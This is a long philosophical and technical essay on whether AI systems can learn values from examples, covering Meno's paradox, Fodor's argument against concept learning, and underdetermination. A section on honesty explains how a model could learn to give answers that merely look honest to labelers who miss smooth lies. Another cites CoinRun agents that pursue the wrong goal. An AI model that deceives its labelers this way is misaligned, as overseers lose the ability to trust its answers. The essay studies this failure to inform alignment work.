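# Can a learner acquire values it could not already recognize?

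## The objection and the terms it uses

People often learn a concept, or a standard of conduct, from examples. An old objection in philosophy holds that this is impossible, because a learner must already understand the concept or standard to see what the examples have in common. The objection also matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Many of its methods rely on examples. People show a system conduct they approve of, or mark which of its answers they prefer. If the objection holds, such training can only bring out values the system already recognizes.

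A developer might try to teach a system tact by showing it several thousand remarks, each labeled "tactful" or "tactless." After a poor presentation, one colleague tells the speaker, "The second half was clear, I'd open with that next time," and the remark is labeled "tactful." Another says, "That was hard to sit through," and the remark is labeled "tactless." The objector points out that a label applies to a whole remark and doesn't show which feature earned it, whether its length, its praise, its mention of next time or its care for the listener's feelings. Someone who already recognizes tact sees at once which of these matters. The objector concludes that a system would already have to recognize tact to understand why the remarks are labeled as they are, and would then have no need of the labels.

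### Plato's version

The puzzle comes from the *Meno*, which Plato probably wrote about 385 BCE, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Plato: Meno*. After Meno, a young aristocrat, fails three times to define virtue, Socrates says that he cannot define it either and proposes that they search together. Meno asks how anyone could search for something without knowing what it is, or recognize it after stumbling on it. Socrates turns this challenge into a dilemma in which people don't need to look for what they know and can't look for what they don't know, since they don't know what to look for. Fordham University's *Meno's Paradox* gives the example of someone who has no idea what a chiliagon is and so cannot tell whether the right answer is a polygon with a thousand angles or one with a thousand and one.

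*Meno's Paradox in Context* (Ebrey, 2014) distinguishes two difficulties. The first is proposing the right answer. Meno could go on forever suggesting that virtue is putting on a hat or clapping your hands, and only luck would bring him to the right definition. The second is recognizing the answer once he has it. People who lose their keys can recognize them because they already know what keys are. But a person who knows only that he wants his nephew's favorite toy might pick it up and put it down again without realizing he had found it. On Ebrey's reading, the search for virtue is as hard as the search for the toy, because Socrates insists that nobody can know anything about virtue before knowing its definition, and he asks for a definition that explains why every virtuous thing is virtuous. A system that only has to sort remarks does not obviously need to meet such a high standard.

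Socrates answers with a myth that the soul learned everything before birth, so what people call learning is recollection. To demonstrate this, he questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry (Oklahoma State University's course reader *Unit 3* reprints the exchange). Socrates asks for the side of a square with twice the area of a two-foot square. The boy says four feet, which gives sixteen square feet instead of eight, then tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he does not know. Socrates draws the diagonals and asks more questions, and the boy sees that the square on the diagonal has the right area. Socrates insists that he taught nothing and was only "eliciting" the boy's opinion, though a skeptic will notice that Socrates drew the diagonals himself.

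Many modern readers look for a reply that doesn't rely on an immortal soul. Gail Fine argues in *Inquiry in the Meno* (2022) that the paradox is valid but has a false premise, because people who lack knowledge can still inquire if they have some true beliefs. Ebrey, writing against an earlier version of that argument, doubts that this is enough, because a belief that could single out the right definition and explain why it is right would seem to be knowledge already.

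Meno's worry about recognition also applies to the teacher. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) defines a dataset as sufficient for a concept if the learner recovers the concept from it, but notes that nobody can verify this without already knowing the concept. A learner might therefore acquire a concept even when nobody can verify that it has.

### The objection step by step

Applied to values, the argument runs as follows.

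1. To learn a value from examples, a learner must see which features make the examples count as examples of it.
2. To see that is already to grasp the value, since recognizing the value consists in just this.
3. So a learner can learn a value from examples only if it already grasps the value.
4. Nobody can learn what they already grasp.
5. So examples never give a learner a new value: either it grasps the value already or it cannot learn it.

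The steps follow from one another, so if the conclusion is wrong, a premise is false or "grasp" changes meaning partway through the argument. Knowing what learning consists of in these systems helps in judging whether either is the case.

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, its weights, of which a large model has billions. In the tact case a remark goes in and a probability *p* comes out, the network's estimate that the remark is tactful. At the start the weights are random and *p* is worthless. Training then repeats one small step many times. A formula, the loss, sets a penalty for the answer. For a remark with the label "tactful" a usual choice is −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the penalty would change if that weight moved a little, and each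 weight then moves a short way downhill:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Language models are trained in at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous number of documents, so the text itself supplies the labels. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples that developers choose, such as sample answers from a helpful assistant.

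### Representing, recognizing and adopting

"Already grasping" tact can mean at least three things. A system *represents* tact if it has an internal state that computes the concept, or if training could give it weights that would. It *recognizes* tact if it sorts new remarks correctly when asked. It *adopts* tact as a value if it is disposed to speak and act tactfully unasked, across situations. A disposition is a stable tendency, which is different from the matching ability. A tactless playwright who writes tactless characters well recognizes tact as well as anybody, but has not adopted it.

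If grasping means representing, the first three steps are close to truisms. A network cannot end up computing something that none of its reachable settings computes. *Complexity and intelligence* restates Plato's answer for machines as the claim that no given machine can learn an arbitrary rule, and that learning by example consists in selecting one rule from the set the machine's architecture allows. But then premise 4 is false. Suppose the random network has a reachable setting that would compute tact. It still sorts remarks no better than chance, so it still has to learn tact.

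If grasping means recognizing, premise 4 is much more plausible, because a system that already sorts new remarks correctly cannot learn to sort them from more examples. The problem is then in the first two premises, which make recognition a condition of learning when it might equally be the result. The training step above does not start by picking out the features that make a remark tactful. It adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, and if training goes well, the system gains an ability to sort remarks that it lacked at the start. A defender of the objection will say that this account hides the problem in the phrase "reachable setting," and the philosopher Jerry Fodor famously argued that a learner must be able to frame a concept before it can test it. That reply deserves an answer, but it is about what the learner can represent, and it does not support the premise that the learner could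 sort the remarks before training.

If acquiring a value means adopting it, premise 2 fails almost immediately. Seeing what makes a remark tactful does not make anyone tactful, so a system could recognize a value perfectly without having acquired it. There may be other obstacles to acquiring it, perhaps including Aristotle's puzzle about how people become just by doing just acts, but they are not part of the numbered argument. The argument's persuasiveness seems to come from a shift in meaning. A reader accepts the early premises thinking of what a learner must be able to represent, but accepts premise 4 thinking of what it can already recognize.

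Researchers can test adoption, at least roughly, by making values compete. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) treats a value as a standard that guides action and is clearest when challenged. Each test scenario offers two actions and involves two values that favor different ones, as tact and frankness might when a friend asks about a bad haircut. The test records which action the model takes, regardless of what it can say about either value. Fine-tuning pretrained models on a single value consistently shifted their choices toward it. Written scenarios cover only a small sample of situations, but they come much closer to measuring adoption than a quiz would.

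### Near relatives in alignment writing

The full argument is surprisingly hard to find in the alignment literature. Several well-known texts come near it and stop.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the value-loading problem of how to cause an AI to pursue the goals its makers have in mind. He comes closest to the objection in a dilemma about timing, which Katja Grace's reading-group guide *Superintelligence 20* quotes. An AI that is still unintelligent "might lack the capability to understand or even represent any humanly meaningful value," while one that is already superintelligent may be able to resist having its motives changed. This resembles Meno's dilemma in that one case is too early for learning and the other too late. But the difficulty is practical, and only the early case is about representing a value, since the late one is about adopting it. Bostrom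 goes on to list ways a machine might learn values, rather than arguing that it cannot. One is "motivational scaffolding," in which the AI runs on temporary goals until its concepts are rich enough for the builders to swap in the intended ones.

*Superintelligence 20* also quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought Bostrom had made the task look harder than it is. He argued that an AI able to manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, and he could not see why it would then be technically difficult to get the AI to follow that morality. He suggested choosing a list of admirable dead people and instructing the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. His argument about understanding is a good one, but the rest assumes that recognizing values is enough, or nearly enough, for an AI to adopt them.

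Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, denies that assumption. He notes that people have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. Similarly, a system clever enough to work out what its operators meant is not compelled to do it. Soares is more optimistic about learning, however, than people who raise the objection. Nobody can write a formal test for whether a video contains a cat, but a system can be trained to recognize cats, and he proposes approaching values in the same indirect way.

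Soares comes nearest to the objection with an example about diamond. Programmers train a system to value diamond, using labels that count carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later the system develops a better physics in which the basic items are protons, neutrons and electrons. Its old test finds no atoms anywhere, so the system rates almost every outcome as equally worthless. It needs a way to find what the labels referred to within its own model of the world. This is close to saying that labels are useless to a learner that cannot already recognize what they refer to. But he treats it as an unsolved engineering problem, and suggests that the system might infer what the labels refer to, just as it infers everything else.

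Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, wrote a short note whose title, *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, sounds like the objection. It concerns a proposal to teach a system human concepts using only value-neutral questions, such as whether a diamond is on its pedestal. Miles claims that such questions cannot determine how people would extend their concepts to very strange situations, because that depends on what people value. On this view, concepts depend on values, but only for cases far from the training data. One could accept all of this and still think that a system can learn tact from labeled remarks.

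### What a pretrained model changes

Bostrom and Soares wrote before large language models, when it was natural to picture a system that had no human concepts until somebody found a way to put them in. A pretrained model, by contrast, has learned to predict text, and computing something like tact helps a great deal in predicting what a character in a novel says after a snub, or how an advice columnist will answer. The model may well have the concept before a developer provides any labeled remarks, and the labels may only indicate which of its many concepts the developer means.

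In this report, *teaching* means giving a system a competence it lacked. *Elicitation* means getting it to use a competence it already has, through training or only a prompt. *Instilling* means giving it a disposition it lacked, whether or not it already had the competence.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) gives evidence that a pretrained model can have moral competence it does not readily show. The study used 2,024 items from the Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' verdicts on everyday conduct. Before any fine-tuning, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than chance when asked directly. The researchers then ran an algorithm that searches, without human labels, for the set of answers the model can best predict from one another. Agreement with the crowdworkers reached at least 81% in all four models tested. In the terms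 above, Llama-3.1-8B seems to have represented much of ordinary morality while failing to recognize it on request. Competence varied by type of question. On a second benchmark, the pretrained Mistral-7B rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense moral judgments, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant or useful.

The labels draw on what was already there, but the model had no concept of tact when its weights were random, and nobody labeled tact for it during pretraining. If fine-tuning only elicits the concept, the model must have learned it in pretraining, so this result does not prove the objection right. One could reply that the random network also had the concept, but only in the weak sense of representing that made premise 4 false. Socrates's myth also involves earlier learning. Fine points out that the theory of recollection gives the soul prenatal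 rather than innate knowledge. The soul learned these things once, and the *Meno* says very little about how.

None of this settles what a pretrained model is disposed to do. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, the model can already simulate both the tactful character and the boor when fine-tuning begins, though it may favor one of them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models, which developers train to score answers as human judges would. The scores favored different values depending on which pretrained model each reward model had started from. In further training experiments, this bias was durable when the researchers varied the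 source and amount of human preference data.

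## Where a new concept can come from

For more than thirty years, Jerry Fodor argued that a learner must be able to think of a concept before it can find out whether the concept fits the examples. If he was right, examples only help a learner choose among concepts it already has. A network's ability to sort remarks after training that it could not sort before would then not show that it had acquired a new concept.

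### Fodor's argument in three versions

Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) distinguishes learning a concept from merely coming to have it. A blow to the head might leave someone with a new concept, but this would not be learning, because the blow gives no evidence of what the concept applies to. Fodor knew of only one process in which experience counts as evidence in the right way, which is forming and testing hypotheses. In a typical experiment, a psychologist shows people various shapes, says which ones are "daxes," and waits for them to work out that a dax is anything small or red.

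To test the hypothesis that daxes are the small or red things, people must already be able to entertain it. Examples make them more or less confident in the hypothesis but do not supply it. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, trace this argument through Fodor's books and report that he called the process "belief fixation." In 1975 he was ambiguous about whether people can learn concepts with parts, such as "small or red," since putting old parts together for the first time might count as learning. He was firm that nobody can learn primitive concepts, those that no combination of other concepts can express, because a hypothesis about a primitive concept would have to contain that concept. On his argument, it follows that nobody can learn a language that expresses more than the language they already think in.

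How much this rules out depends on how many concepts are primitive. In 1981 Fodor argued that nearly every concept with its own word is primitive. He thought philosophers and linguists had failed to define words in simpler terms, except for technical terms such as "prime number." He also denied that a concept could be a mental picture of a typical case, because such pictures don't combine as thoughts do. For example, you can't work out what a typical brown cow looks like from a typical brown thing and a typical cow. On this view, even the concept of a carburetor is innate, and experience triggers it rather than teaches it. Fodor wrote that he didn't expect to convince his readers and wasn't convinced himself. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated carburetors. His objection makes the conclusion hard to believe but doesn't show which step of the argument is wrong.

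*LOT 2* (2008) drops the claim about primitive concepts and applies the argument to all of them.

1. Learning a concept means testing a hypothesis about what falls under it.
2. To test the hypothesis, a learner must think of things as falling under the concept.
3. Anyone who can think of things in that way already has the concept.
4. So a learner has the concept before the test begins, and cannot learn it by testing.

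Fodor had tried out this version at a 2005 symposium, and the transcript, the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), gives his example. Suppose the concept of a bachelor is the same as the concept of an unmarried man. To confirm this, a learner has to think about being an unmarried man, and anyone who can do that already has the concept of a bachelor. By 2008 he had decided that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused."

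For Fodor, having a concept means being able to think about something. Fodor (2004) complained that psychologists routinely test whether people have a concept by checking whether they can tell the things that fall under it from the things that don't. He resisted any test based on sorting because, in his view, people sort things by thinking about them, so the thinking has to come first. But he never explained what counts as thinking about something, so it is difficult to say whether an untrained network can do it.

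### Why it seems to cover neural networks

Rule and Piantadosi point out that Fodor's argument about minds seems to apply equally to neural networks. A network's architecture, meaning the layout of its calculation, fixes its hypothesis space, the set of rules it could end up with after training. For example, a tiny network might multiply the number of compliments in a remark by one weight and the number of words by another, add the results, and answer "tactful" if the total is above zero. Training could make it favor compliments or short remarks, but not favor compliments in short remarks and mark them down in long ones, because no pair of weights computes that rule. A large language model has a vastly bigger hypothesis space, but training still only adjusts its weights within a space its designers fixed beforehand.

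In 1950, Alan Turing wrote that a learning machine may seem paradoxical, because a machine's rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and so they can never change. He resolved this by saying that the rules that change in learning are more modest ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity." In a neural network, the formula for adjusting the weights stays fixed throughout training, while the weights, which are the temporary rules, change at every step.

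This explains how a machine with fixed rules can learn. Fodor could accept it, since he denied only that the change amounts to learning a concept.

### Learning without a hypothesis in mind

Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, deny both that testing a hypothesis is circular and that testing is the only way to learn. They imagine a dancer who has missed the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight moves. She watches the other students and builds up a description of the dance, correcting it as she goes. When she lacks only one move, she watches again, sees that the dancers "cast up" before the final turn, and knows at once that this completes the sequence. She puts the whole description together only after that. She had all her evidence before she had the concept of the full dance, so she cannot have needed the concept to gather the evidence.

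Margolis and Laurence suggest that if the dancer is less sure and watches again to check, the learning takes a while and she acquires the concept partway through. This seems right, but she already knew what casting up was. The example shows that people can learn concepts with parts, which Fodor had allowed until 2008, but not whether they can learn primitive ones.

For those, they turn to learning that involves no hypotheses. People memorize a phone number without first guessing what it is. A child who sees zebras for the first time stores how they look and links this to a new mental symbol. The child also assumes that animals of one kind share a hidden nature, so they withdraw the label from anything that turns out to be a horse. Together, these habits make the symbol respond to zebras in the right way, and on Fodor's own theory of meaning that is enough to make it a concept of zebras.

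Fodor replied that the child learns a theory about zebras and acquires the concept along the way, without learning it. He noted that the ancient Greeks could think about stars even though they believed stars were holes in the heavens. Margolis and Laurence answer that odd cases like this one can't establish an impossibility. They argue that the child's mind is performing its function of reliably extracting information from its surroundings, which is very different from gaining a concept through a lucky blow to the head.

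At the symposium Fodor gave a different defense. The psychologist Jean Mandler argued that babies form their earliest concepts by finding patterns in how things move, without testing anything. Fodor answered that every theory of how thought goes beyond the data is a form of hypothesis testing. That definition is broad enough to include adjusting a network's weights. But Margolis and Laurence observe that if the testing is only implicit, there is no reason to think the learner explicitly represented the concept beforehand. Training a network does not involve forming the finished rule for tact and then checking it against the labels. An engineer can call that rule one hypothesis among many, but this does not show that the network represented it beforehand.

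A related reply is that learning can transform the features a learner uses to compare things. Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, describe processes that do this and so produce new similarities, on which new concepts can be based. Training can do something like this inside a network, so that two tactful remarks that share almost no words come to produce similar internal states. Fodor could still say, correctly, that the architecture allowed for those states from the start, but this only shows that they were possible.

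### Learning to count

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey accepts that most everyday concepts are primitive, but thinks that people and animals regularly acquire new primitives. Her simplest case is the indigo bunting, which migrates by the stars. Nestlings watch the night sky turn and store the pattern of stars around the center of rotation. When researchers raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point, the birds later took that point for north. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, Carey (2014) stresses that the bird computes north from what it sees, and never chooses among candidates. Rule and Piantadosi doubt that the bird's north is a concept, since it isn't clearly available for any other kind of thinking.

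Number is a better test. Infants can track up to three individual objects and roughly judge larger quantities. According to Carey, neither ability lets them represent exactly seven, nor does the language they learn as toddlers, which includes words such as "a" and "some." American middle-class children learn to recite the number words shortly after they turn two, but at first the words are placeholders, and "one, two, three, four" means no more to them than "a, b, c, d." They then learn what "one" means, "two" some seven to nine months later, and then "three" and "four." Eventually they notice that when they count three things, the last word they say is also the word for how many there are. They can then draw an analogy between the next word in the list and one more thing in the set, which gives them the meaning of "seven." Carey calls this process Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher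 W. V. Quine.

A grey parrot named Alex seems to have made a similar leap. His trainer, Irene Pepperberg, taught him the words for sets of one to six things and for the matching numerals. He then learned names for the numerals 7 and 8, and that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 bigger than 7. Nobody had used either name for a set of objects, and given what he had learned, 7 could have stood for any number above six. But the first time someone showed him seven treats and asked how many there were, he gave the right word. With eight he said "seven" and immediately corrected himself.

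Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, objects that bootstrapping presupposes the power that Carey wants it to explain. A child has to understand the analogy to use it. And any finite number of counted sets fits infinitely many possible meanings of "seven," so Rey thinks a child who settles on one must be confirming a hypothesis it could already express. He distinguishes what a mind could express in principle, its semantic power, from what it can actually use in thought. He grants that bootstrapping may increase what a mind can use, but argues that it leaves semantic power unchanged.

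Carey replies that, on this usage, a child possesses every concept it could ever develop, and she calls such possession "unproblematic, but empty." Nobody denies that the concepts people end up with were possible outcomes of their development. If infants turned out to have enough logic to define the whole numbers, she would stop claiming that learning them increases expressive power, and claim only to have explained how children come to use arithmetic. A computer model that Piantadosi and colleagues published in 2012 shows that the logical route is possible. It learned to count by combining logical operations with ready-made concepts for sets of one to four, after trying more than 11,000 hypotheses. Carey doubts that children learn to count this way.

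Rey may well be right about semantic power. That would hardly matter for the question about tact, because a developer wants to know whether training can make a concept available for use, and Rey and Carey agree that learning can do that.

### Thinking of something by luck

Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, grants Fodor much more than the other critics do. He accepts for the sake of argument that all concept learning is hypothesis testing, and that anyone able to think of a concept has it. He questions only the assumption that a learner who thinks of a concept must have had the ability to think of it. A terrible golfer who hits a hole in one with the help of a tree and a gust of wind still lacks the ability to hit holes in one. Someone can also happen to draw ball number 58 from a bag of 10,000 without having the ability to draw that ball.

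Many cognitive scientists think that minds test hypotheses in a partly random way. The learner makes up a theory, changes a piece of it at random and keeps the change if the new theory fits the data better, or occasionally even if it fits worse. Deigan applies this to a child who divides objects into magnets, which attract one another, and things that magnets do not affect. Some objects fit neither class. A random change then adds a third class, magnetic objects, which magnets attract but which do not attract one another. The new theory fits what the child has seen better, so the child keeps it. The child first thought of something as magnetic by luck, but later became able to do so reliably because the evidence supported the theory.

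Deigan argues that the child constructs each theory on the spot, as English speakers construct sentences they have never stored. The theory therefore doesn't have to be there in advance, the way ball 58 has to be in the bag before anyone can draw it. Being able to produce some member of an enormous set does not imply being able to produce a given member. Checking a theory against the evidence isn't a matter of luck, but neither is the easy putt a golfer makes after a lucky shot lands a foot from the hole. He has still not acquired the ability to play the hole that well.

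The reply depends on what "able" means. Deigan admits that someone might define a technical sense in which people are able to do whatever they do, but he doubts that this sense would have much to do with having a concept. His reply also fits neural networks less well than the child. As Rule and Piantadosi note, the reply works only where chance plays a critical part in choosing the hypothesis. Developers start a network from random weights and usually shuffle the examples, but the network reaches a finished rule for tact through a very large number of small adjustments rather than a single random draw.

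### Possession as a matter of degree

Rule and Piantadosi challenge Fodor's assumption that a new primitive concept would add to what a mind can express. They argue that human minds are universal computers, since people can learn programming languages and reason about what programs will do. A universal computer, as Turing defined it in 1936, can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. If concepts are computations, a universal mind can already express every concept, so learning must be something other than an increase in what the mind can express.

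Real minds have limited memory, so learning adds to what they can express. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at a time, so it cannot have a thought made of six. If it splits the six symbols into two groups of three and names each group, it can have the thought by combining the two names.

More generally, Rule and Piantadosi propose that learning reduces the information a mind still needs to pick out a concept. They illustrate this with a family of word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*. Every program in the family has a full keyboard, so a user can produce any text on any of them. If a program has only the keyboard, the user has to supply the entire book, which is about 489,000 characters. Because English is fairly predictable, each character carries only a little more than one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.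 The total is about 587,000 bits.

Another program also has 19 unlabeled buttons, each of which adds one chapter, and the user only has to press them in the right order. There are 19! possible orders, so the user supplies log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits. A further version has a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences. Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits for putting these in order, but that figure is a natural logarithm, and the equivalent in bits is about 52,400.

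| Program | What the user must supply | Share of the book's information already in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 bits | almost none |
| A button for each sentence | about 52,400 bits | about 91% |
| A button for each chapter | about 57 bits | about 99.99% |
| One button for the whole book | a single decision | practically all |

They define possession in the same way for any concept *c*:

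degree of possession of *c* = T(*c*) − R(*c*)

T(*c*) is the total information needed to specify the concept, and R(*c*) is the part that the learner must still get from outside. For the program with sentence buttons, R(*c*) is 587,000 − 52,400, or 534,600 bits. (The paper's 94% for this program should be 91%, because of the same slip.) All four programs can produce *The Hobbit*, but it would be strange to say that the plain keyboard already contains it, or that an untrained network already contains the concept of tact.

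The definition also weakens Fodor's distinction between learning a concept and coming to believe a hypothesis. If a learner gives a hypothesis probability *p*, selecting it takes −log₂ *p* bits. When evidence raises *p* from 1/1,024 to 1/2, selecting the hypothesis takes one bit instead of ten. By this measure the learner now possesses the concept more fully, whereas Fodor would say that only the learner's belief has changed. Possession can even be negative, because someone with firm intuitions about space and time may need more information to learn relativity than it takes to state it.

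The measure is hard to use. Nobody knows how many bits the concept of tact contains, and the number would depend somewhat on the language used to describe it, although researchers have more practical measures for language models. For anyone training a system, the important difference is between a learner that needs three labeled remarks and one that needs three million. A defender of Fodor could reject the definition and insist that a learner either can think of a concept or can't, but that would ignore this difference.

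### What a learner needs beforehand

Part of Fodor's argument still holds, because no examples can teach a learner a concept outside its hypothesis space. The mechanism a bunting uses to find north, for example, will never produce the concept of a carburetor. Even a concept inside that space can be learned only if training can reach it from the learner's starting point with the examples, memory and time available, so a universal computer, which can express every concept, may still never learn most of them.

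So a learner must be able to reach a concept but need not already grasp it, and even an untrained network can meet that condition. To succeed, the objection must show that training cannot give a system a concept it does not yet grasp. Fodor himself did not claim this. In 2008 he suggested that people first learn a stereotype from experience, and that the brain then produces the concept by a process that is not reasoning and so, in his view, not learning. On that account, people still gain a new concept because of the examples they met.

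## Why examples alone do not pick out one value

A learner that can form the concept of tact can also form countless other concepts, and many of them fit the same labeled remarks. The objector can therefore argue that examples never single out the intended value, so something in the learner must already favor it. This is a better argument than Meno's because it does not depend on the claim that a learner must recognize a value before learning it.

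### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose a system registers only whether a remark contains praise, whether it is short and whether it mentions next time. These three yes-or-no facts distinguish 2³ = 8 kinds of remark. A rule for tact labels each kind "tactful" or "tactless," so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. After the system has seen labeled examples of five kinds, 2³ = 8 rules still fit. For each of the three remaining kinds, four of these rules give "tactful" and four give "tactless." If the system treats every rule as equally likely, the examples give it no reason to favor either label for a kind it hasn't seen.

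Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, does a similar count in *Magical Categories* (2008) for black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2^65,536 such images, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into those that fall under a concept and those that don't. A learner with no preference among these divisions would need a label for every possible image.

A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to learn one rule rather than another when both fit the data. A network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, its starting weights and the way training adjusts them. When developers fine-tune a pretrained model, what it learned from text also affects which rule it learns.

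It is doubtful that a preference for simple rules would be enough to pick out one value. The reason comes from "grue", a concept that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented in the 1950s. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date, say January 1, 2100, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, but the rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give different predictions for emeralds that people first examine in 2100.

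Which of two rules is simpler depends on the language used to state them. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen," which means blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise, so "green" would seem contrived to them. Goodman answered that people are right to rely on "green" because they have a long record of using it successfully in predictions, which is a fact about the word's users that the emeralds alone would not reveal.

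### Honest answers and answers that look honest

The rivals that matter in training are usually much more ordinary than grue. Suppose developers want a model to learn the rule "the answer is honest," and the rival is "the answer looks honest to the labeler." Suppose also that the learner initially gives the intended rule a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and the rival 2⁻⁵, or one in 32. The rival is then 2¹⁵ times as probable, a lead of 15 bits. These numbers are invented, but a rule that depends only on how an answer looks could well start out more probable than one that depends on whether the speaker is lying.

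Bayes's rule tells the learner how to change the odds after each label:

new odds = old odds × P(label if the intended rule is right) ÷ P(label if the rival is right)

Most answers that look honest are honest. Both rules make the labels on those answers equally probable, so such examples don't change the odds between the rules, however many the learner sees. Only a case where the rules make different labels probable can change the odds, such as an honest-looking answer that someone has checked against the records and found to be a lie.

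Assume that labels are wrong at random 10% of the time. The label "dishonest" on the smooth lie then has a probability of 0.9 if the intended rule is right and 0.1 if the rival is right. It multiplies the odds by nine, which is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. One time in ten the label is wrong and the odds move just as far the other way, so the average gain is

0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17 ≈ 2.54 bits

The intended rule therefore becomes as probable as the rival after about six separating cases (15 ÷ 2.54). If one example in 1,000 separates the rules, that takes about 5,900 examples. Around ten separating cases would make the intended rule a thousand times as probable as the rival.

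This learner does not recognize honesty at the start. It would call the smooth lie honest, because it considers the rival rule much more probable than the intended one. To learn honesty, it needs only to give the intended rule some probability and to see some correctly labeled cases on which the two rules disagree. So a learner must have an inductive bias, but the bias can be far too weak to count as recognizing the value, and Meno's conclusion does not follow.

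The labels are the weak point, because a smooth lie separates the rules by looking honest to the labeler, who will label it correctly only after finding out more. If the labeler is fooled in exactly these cases, each one adds an average of 2.54 bits to the rival's lead. After six such cases the lead is about 30 bits, and further data only increases it.

Labelers may also catch some lies and miss others. If a share *q* of the labels on separating cases follows the intended rule, the average gain per case is (2*q* − 1) × 3.17 bits. More data therefore helps only if labelers get more than half of these cases right. If they get 60% right, closing the gap takes about 24 separating cases, or about 23,700 examples.

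### An agent that ran past the coin

Researchers have produced the same kind of failure in neural networks, although networks do not carry out this calculation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the right end. They call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

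The training levels varied a great deal, but going right always led to the coin, so training did not separate "get the coin" from "go right." The agent's inductive bias evidently favored going right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

A few examples that distinguish the intended goal from another are not always enough to teach it. In a maze game, researchers first kept a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around that corner. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line, but nothing in its training indicated whether the color or the shape mattered. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs.

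*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes part of the problem to what training maximizes. The standard method, domain randomization, trains the agent to get the highest average score across randomly varied levels. If the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000, an otherwise perfect agent that always runs right loses only 0.01 of its 10 points on average. The alternative trains the agent to keep its worst expected regret low, where regret is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. On the unusual level, the same agent's regret is the full 10 points.

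The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes the average score, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst expected regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than domain randomization, though they did not always find the policy they were meant to find. Such methods help a developer find cases that separate two goals, but those cases must still be scored correctly, which is easy when the goal is reaching a coin and much harder when it is honesty.

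### Inferring values from behavior

A system might instead try to infer people's values from their behavior, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior does not determine values even if the system prefers simple explanations. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior. People are not perfectly rational, so the system has to infer both.

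Suppose Ann always softens her criticism. Each row below predicts exactly the same behavior.

| What Ann wants | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| To spare people's feelings | Fairly sensibly, with ordinary human biases |
| Nothing | She would behave this way whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does at each moment | She always picks the worst option by her own standard |
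| To hurt people's feelings | She acts as the Ann in the top row would, on the opposite of what she wants |

Any reward function fits any behavior, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behavior from that reward function. More observation cannot help, since the proof assumes that the system already knows what Ann would do in every situation, including what she would say about her values.

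A preference for simplicity does little to rule out the absurd rows. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any program that describes Ann's wants and her planner can also compute her behavior, by applying the planner to the wants. A few more instructions turn that behavior into the account "she wants to do exactly what she does." So the accounts in the middle three rows are never much longer than the shortest account that fits. The account on which Ann wants to hurt people is about as short as the sensible one, because it only reverses the sign of her wants and makes her planner reverse it back.

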